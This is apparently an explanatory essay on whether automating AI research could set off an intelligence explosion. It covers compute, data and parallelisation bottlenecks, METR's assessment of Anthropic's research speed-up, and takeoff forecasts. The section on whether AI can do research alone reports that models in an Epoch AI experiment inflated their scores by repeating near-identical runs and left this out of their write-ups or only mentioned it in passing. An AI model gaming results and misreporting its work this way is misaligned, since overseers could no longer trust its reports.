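Davidson's argument, based on the past ten years, assumes that progress came from researchers' ideas. Epoch AI has since questioned how much those ideas contributed. The best guess in its newsletter is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would differ about a millionfold in efficiency, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

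Better training data could account for much of the gap. In an early experiment with distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of the compute.

The other explanation is that a few old ideas became more valuable as models grew. The evidence comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the source of the very low estimate in Tadepalli's analysis. They compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of leading models in their data, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the innovations they studied. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better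 rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. A company that adopted both and then only built bigger models would have seen its measured efficiency rise every year, even with no further new ideas.

In a software explosion, training runs can't keep growing like that. A 2026 Forethought essay on data considers the case where software progress is half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, lowering the average estimate that Chan and colleagues use from 1.39 to 0.70, low enough for progress to fizzle out. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block a software explosion.

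It also weakens Davidson's point about near-frontier experiments, because growing training runs may partly explain why progress continued as those experiments became scarcer.

But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and they didn't test the improvements that companies make after the main training run. Epoch AI observes that models improved during a recent year when training compute hardly grew, which suggests that data was the cause. If software improves tenfold a year, older estimates of r that assumed threefold improvement are too low.

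Epoch AI's newsletter argues that compute constraints will probably prevent an explosion, but still gives a probability of about 15% to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Davidson had put 10 to 40% on almost the same event, so their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

### Data

AI learns from data, much of it produced by people, and an intelligence explosion would soon exhaust what AI can learn from people. Forethought's essay argues that this would slow the early stages but not prevent acceleration. The quantity of data matters least, because part of software progress is reaching the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

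The quality of training data is a bigger problem. Companies now improve it largely by extracting what experts already know. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than any expert, it has no one better to copy, so it would have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check.

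New techniques could also slow progress. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. They would have learned far less from the original paper alone. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and current AI learns poorly from a few examples. AI that matches human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall behind them on the ones it invents. AI could write new training material for each technique, but that would take time and compute.

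Forethought argues that data problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the data problems, those steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to make the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

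The weak point is the assumption that the proportion stays the same. That assumption is reasonable where AI can check its own work quickly. For example, a small test will often show within hours whether a new training method reduces errors. But where real-world results take a long time, thinking for longer is a poor substitute for them.

Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. But no recording would follow anything for more than four months, so the recordings would be of little use for learning the long-term effects of a drug or an altered gene. This would limit what AI could do in biology more than it would limit AI's work on improving AI inside the data centre.

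Forethought thinks a shortage of training data that shows good research judgement could also plausibly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less material that shows how to choose which research to pursue. This shortage would make the takeoff start later but wouldn't make it slower.

### Time that extra workers can't shorten

Some AI research has slow feedback too, because a main training run takes months. Chan and colleagues calculate that software efficiency would be doubling every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast, so it would double several times during a single run.

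A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. After nine doublings, its software would be about 500 times as efficient. If it then cut a 90-day run to nine days, the new model would still be trained with about 50 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) as the old one. It would be worse than a model from a full-length run, but it would be ready in time to help develop the next one. Long training runs therefore slow the loop without obviously stopping it, although, as Ord argues, any minimum length for a round of improvement would eventually end the acceleration.

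The economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a project can absorb only so much research effort at any moment. If every engineer in the world turned up at a robot factory to make it more productive, its output would not double within ten minutes. The engineers would have to identify, install and test improvements, and some of those steps can't start until others finish. The limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which includes simulators that let engineers test several changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

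The standard growth equation has no such limit. Each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell thinks no such factor can stay constant indefinitely.

He distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves as quickly as research effort grows, the usual calculation holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

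Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy knows everything the others know without years of training, and copies can share code and results. Trammell expects a large one-time jump for this reason. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more pessimistic and expects more loss and repetition as companies put more agents and compute into a problem.

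Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. It would also help to measure how much this limit rises with better coordination tools, since his argument depends on how quickly it rises. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but that we can't use the usual evidence to predict when.

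### Tasks that AI can't do

Until automation is complete, people can be the bottleneck. If they have to do a tenth of the work in each research project, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times as fast. Human researchers are like the vans in the earlier example of vans and drivers.

The limit is less strict if AI can partly make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of its own. In the simplest such model, with enough compute for experiments, progress accelerates once r multiplied by AI's share of the tasks exceeds 1. With an r of 1.39, AI would have to do about 72% of the tasks.

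Companies can also change how they do research. Forethought expects that AI systems working without people would use crude methods, such as constant checking and testing, to get around tasks they were bad at. It defines human parity as the point when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its people alone. It thinks that by then the two together might supply ten times the original amount of research labour, which would make software progress roughly three times as fast and AI progress overall about twice as fast. On this view, AI progress would accelerate substantially before AI could do every task.

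It is hard to say how long AI would take to learn the remaining tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem within a few years. In both fields, he says, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. That seems right for making a given model train faster, but less so for deciding which line of research will matter in two years, because the answer arrives too slowly for AI to practise that many times.

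Still, there is no strong reason to think any of this work will stay beyond AI forever. Unless people deliberately keep some tasks for themselves, this limit mostly affects when an explosion starts. A law requiring people to review every large training run would create a similar bottleneck for as long as governments enforced it.

### The sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) combines several of these limits in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

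Suppose the feedback loop has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain in AI then produces a further gain a fifth as large, which produces another a twenty-fifth as large, and the total is 1.25 times the original gain. At a tenth of the strength, the total is 1.11 times. AI would be a useful research tool, but progress would stop if people stopped working on it.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) lists Naam's main arguments. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last. Accelerating progress would take exponentially more compute and money. There is also no sign yet that progress has accelerated.

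These arguments are more convincing together. AI helps with research far more than it used to, and companies have multiplied their spending over the same period. If progress has merely held steady despite both, better AI may only be offsetting the rising difficulty of the work.

The claim that progress hasn't accelerated is the easiest to test, and newer evidence counts against it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. The estimate is uncertain, and Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, have found acceleration as well. According to Smith, they emphasise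 that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so rising research costs don't by themselves show that the acceleration would slow or stop. In the past, companies had to hire more people and buy more chips to keep progress going. After full automation, better software would supply much of the extra labour. The costs that would still matter are for inputs software can't supply, and compute is by far the most important of these.

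AI's limited share of research weakens the loop today, but this could be temporary. In the simple model above, the loop's strength is proportional to the share of tasks that AI does. If AI now did a fifth of them, full automation would make the loop five times stronger, enough to close the smaller of Naam's gaps but not the larger. So the lasting part of his case also depends mostly on compute.

Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Even if he is right, there may not be much more time. Smith, who published the essay and is agnostic about its conclusion, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

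### Which limits could prevent an explosion?

In the growth equation, progress accelerates as long as the exponent x is above zero. A limit that reduces the growth rate by the same proportion at every stage does not change x. If Forethought is right, scarce data is a limit of this kind. Halving the pace throughout would stretch the 17 months in the calculation by Chan and colleagues to 34 months without changing the shape of the curve. A late start to automation would not change x either.

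Other limits reduce x itself. This happens if software progress depends on ever larger training runs, or if coordination tools can't keep up with the number of AI researchers. A small reduction makes the acceleration gentler, but one large enough to take x below zero makes progress slow down, however fast it was at the start.

A shortage of near-frontier experiments would cap the pace of software progress, as would any tasks that people keep for themselves. Whether the cap prevents an explosion depends on how high it is. Few people would call twice today's pace an explosion. But if ρ is −0.2, the cap is 32 times today's pace, at which software would improve as much in eleven days as it now does in a year.

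Two METR researchers (2026) reviewed a similar list of bottlenecks. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The need for ever-larger training runs is probably the limit most likely to prevent a software explosion, because even a moderate dependence on them would push most estimates of r below 1. If it does prevent one, AI progress could still accelerate as companies add chips, but only as fast as they can build the factories and data centres.

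## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now does some of it, so its effect should be visible inside the companies. But most of what the public knows about that effect comes from the companies themselves, as AP (2026) noted when METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason.

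### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and together worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

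The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate is "around twice", for well-specified tasks only, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

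The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the model Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

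METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders had no good way to check this. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that the model was simply bigger than its predecessors, in which case the jump might be temporary. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

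METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers speed up. The removed evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible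 interpretations.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

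The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

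### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it has sped them up about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She starts from METR's public findings, so her estimate depends on the doubling being real and on AI having caused most of it.

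Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply its old half plus the whole increase, or three times as much as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range of 2.5 to 3 to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused are both uncertain. The calculation assumes that when benchmark scores grow twice as fast, effective compute does too.

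Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that ρ is 0, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour, if compute for experiments has grown no faster than before.

The choice of ρ affects the answer, as the table shows for equal weights.

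| ρ | Labour needed for twice the software progress | Labour needed for three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| −1 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace, so Cotra raises her estimate from 4–9 to about 10. She says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

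How much to add depends on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. If r is 1.4 and software efficiency used to triple every year, progress at 2.5 times the old pace would need about 6 times the labour at first, 14 times after four months and 66 times after a year. Cotra's figure makes sense if AI has been the main cause for only a few months, which is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025.

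Cotra compares a tenfold rise in labour here to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day outside. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses a similar definition. AI gives a fourfold speed-up if Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely when he wrote the post. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

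The assumption about experiments may be the weakest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute could still have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. Tadepalli's example gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, software progress 2.5 times as fast would require 5.3 times the labour if research compute stayed on its old trend, but 3 times if it had doubled relative to that trend.

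Tadepalli concludes that AI directly caused less than half of the acceleration. AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra compute too, if Anthropic bought that compute because of AI. But a software intelligence explosion has to work without extra chips, so only the direct effect is relevant to forecasting one.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is divided up. The first measure is the source of Chan and colleagues' report that AI's share of research and development rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, counting only work that AI led with high-level human supervision.

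This is a steep rise, but the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. They might achieve some of that with help from AI that they supervise more closely, which the 26% doesn't include. The figure also doesn't account for how valuable the work AI has taken over is.

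Anthropic also reported in June that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person per day as in the years before 2025. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model he tried gives a gain of more than twofold from coding tools alone. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His result is well below Cotra's tenfold, but it is a lower bound and covers only coding.

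Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

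Asking staff how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated the time people save from the value of what they produce. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but may have needed only one. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

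This matters for Cotra's estimate because she finds some support for it in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Their figure is surprisingly close to hers, but if people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, the match could easily be a coincidence.

OpenAI published a report on the acceleration of its own research in September 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, cites that report, along with studies of software engineering, dataset creation and tuning systems towards a fixed target, as evidence that AI can do several parts of AI research. This claim is compatible with Naam's more sceptical reading of OpenAI's data, since a model could do many kinds of short task and still be unable to run a project.

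The tests are also becoming less useful, because a test that every new model passes can make progress look slower than it is. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic became less confident in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, partly because its models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer captured improvements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR having the same problem with public models.

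### Can AI do the research alone?

Owen and Bye report an experiment in which AI had to carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent their own technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

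Neither Sol nor Fable 5 produced a method that came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that didn't come from the method, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

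Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that some would score well by luck. Their notes show they recognised that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person would therefore have to check all of the work carefully, which cancels some of the time saved.

Having good ideas wasn't the only difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details, but neither matched the original result. Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial, unacknowledged copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

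Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that score highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

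These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because Epoch AI tested whether a model could run a project by itself, whereas METR looked at a company where skilled people choose the projects and check the results. A model that writes and debugs code in minutes could save those people a lot of time even if it had poor judgement about what to try next. Anthropic's staff also have unreleased models and far more compute than 3,000 processor hours. SDPO is also only one paper, and another topic might have given a different score.

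But the failures are evidence against treating a tenfold rise in labour as nearly full automation. If people still choose the research and catch the mistakes, their time limits how much further research can speed up until models learn to do both. Owen and Bye expect models to improve, because recent ones did far better than those from a year earlier would have.

### Does a doubled pace mean that the loop sustains itself?

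One would expect a doubled pace if AI had begun to improve itself. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Forethought researcher Davidson divides this feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have added a great deal of labour. The second link also looks stronger. Compute for experiments can't be as strict a limit as some economists thought, or the extra labour would have made little difference. This rules out ρ = −1 in the table above, but a limit could still appear after labour has grown a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He sees only slight evidence for the third link, from the part of the acceleration that didn't come from extra effort. Someone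 who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should put more weight on this link, since progress must then have become easier for some other reason.

The pace of progress can also nearly double without such a loop. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research then, so a new training method is the more natural explanation. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that faster progress. This makes the newer acceleration more impressive but doesn't show what caused it, and the public has only METR's judgement for the 80% that it attributes to AI.

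Even if AI caused all of the speed-up, it could fade. Suppose AI made researchers ten times as productive overnight and then never improved their productivity again. With Cotra's equal weights and the same r of 1.4, software progress would at first be 3.2 times as fast as before. But researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner, and the pace would fall to 1.9 times the old one after six months and 1.5 times after a year. Someone who measured the pace at six months would find that it had nearly doubled, even though it was still falling.

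With full automation and a fixed number of chips, the pace would keep rising only if r were above 1. METR's figure isn't a direct test of that, because people were still doing much of the work and because an average over about a year doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

The number of chips wasn't fixed either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady growth in compute doesn't explain why progress sped up, but there would have been less progress without it. Davidson therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come soon, and only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

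## How long would the explosion take, according to the forecasts?

Forecasts of the time between automated AI research and superintelligence range from days to more than ten years. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but forecasters also use different start and end points.

### A sudden jump or broad growth?

In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, according to a sponsor's note in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to learn to improve itself and suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected many small innovations, spread across many organisations that copy and trade with one another, to speed up the whole economy without any single project getting far ahead.

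Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expected growth to be continuous, but very fast. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. At 3% growth a year, output takes more than 20 years to double, and even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

Progress can be very fast without a jump. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this transition would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. He thought effective compute would by then be growing at least fivefold a year and perhaps a hundredfold. Takeoff would last almost six years at the slower rate and two years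 at the faster one.

But the gap might be much smaller than 10,000-fold. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and training a model three times larger takes about ten times the compute, because it also learns from more data. If a tenfold increase were enough, crossing the gap would take 17 months or six months at the same growth rates. The gap could still be large, because AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it could do a fifth of them long before the rest. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700 without coming close to doing all of it.

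Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The two columns describe the same expected future, but the takeoff looks slower when measured from an earlier point. Davidson thought AI would automate AI research before most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development. He also guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

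He said the numbers were still changing, and they depended on how hard AGI is to build. If AGI needed 100,000 times less compute than he assumed, the chance of a takeoff within a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

### Three years of progress in one, or ten?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, forecasts in more detail what happens after full automation. The forecast starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900, while the number of chips stays fixed.

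Davidson and Houlden first estimated how much faster software would improve straight away. Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up, because more researchers duplicate more of each other's work. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and making them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, on the low side because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

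They next estimated r, which determines whether progress speeds up from there. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to about 4, using the same kinds of adjustment as Eth and Davidson. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would be fixed, to 1.7 because training runs would stop getting larger, and to 1.2 because researchers would use up easy ideas before 2030. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. The median of 1.2 depends on so many adjustments in both directions that it reflects judgement more than measurement.

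An r of 1.2 produces only a gentle acceleration in this model. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, where p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden set p at 0.3, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. The comparable figure in the calculation by Chan and colleagues was 1.40, which would make it 85%.

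Their third estimate was that the limits of software are 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Two to six of those would let AI match human learning, and the rest are a guess about how far learning can improve on the brain. Part of the guess comes from a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, which suggests that the brain learns from far too little data for its size. James Tillman, also at Forethought, doubts this in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), because it implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

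The model then drew random values from these ranges. It gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means the combined progress from software and compute in a year at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

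These results depend little on AI continuing to improve itself after full automation. To make three years of progress in one, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average. Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least that large, so the model would give nearly the same answer if progress jumped at full automation and then held steady for a year. Making ten years of progress in one requires a factor of 20, which the initial speed-up has a 17% chance of reaching. Across the simulations, the cases where progress then accelerates and those where it slows seem to roughly cancel out.

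The forecast therefore depends mostly on what 900 times as much labour would achieve with the same chips. The model assumes that labour and compute are on the dividing line between substitutes and complements (ρ = 0). If ρ were −0.4, progress could reach at most 5.7 times today's pace, just short of the six times needed to fit three years of progress into one.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They think progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, and plausibly ten times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Their view falls between earlier ones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found days or weeks plausible in 2014. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold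 improvement in algorithms.

Three years also separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. If AI already matched the best researchers, the same amount of progress would probably make it much better than people in many fields. The forecast doesn't cover whether such AI would count as superintelligence.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a faster scenario, in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

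In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

By then the AI Futures Project had also replaced its forecasting model. In the December 2025 version, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments (a skill the project calls research taste), and finally improves itself to superintelligence. With compute fixed, better taste alone usually isn't enough to sustain an acceleration. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20% longer than the last, and the doublings get shorter in only 38% of simulations.

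Growing compute makes up some of the difference. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure so much partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, which could matter within three years even if they don't within one.

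In the model, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoffs, as Eth and Davidson also argue. Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure of this link, because a later arrival would leave a larger compute overhang, which could speed up takeoff.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasters' timelines only slightly.

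The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

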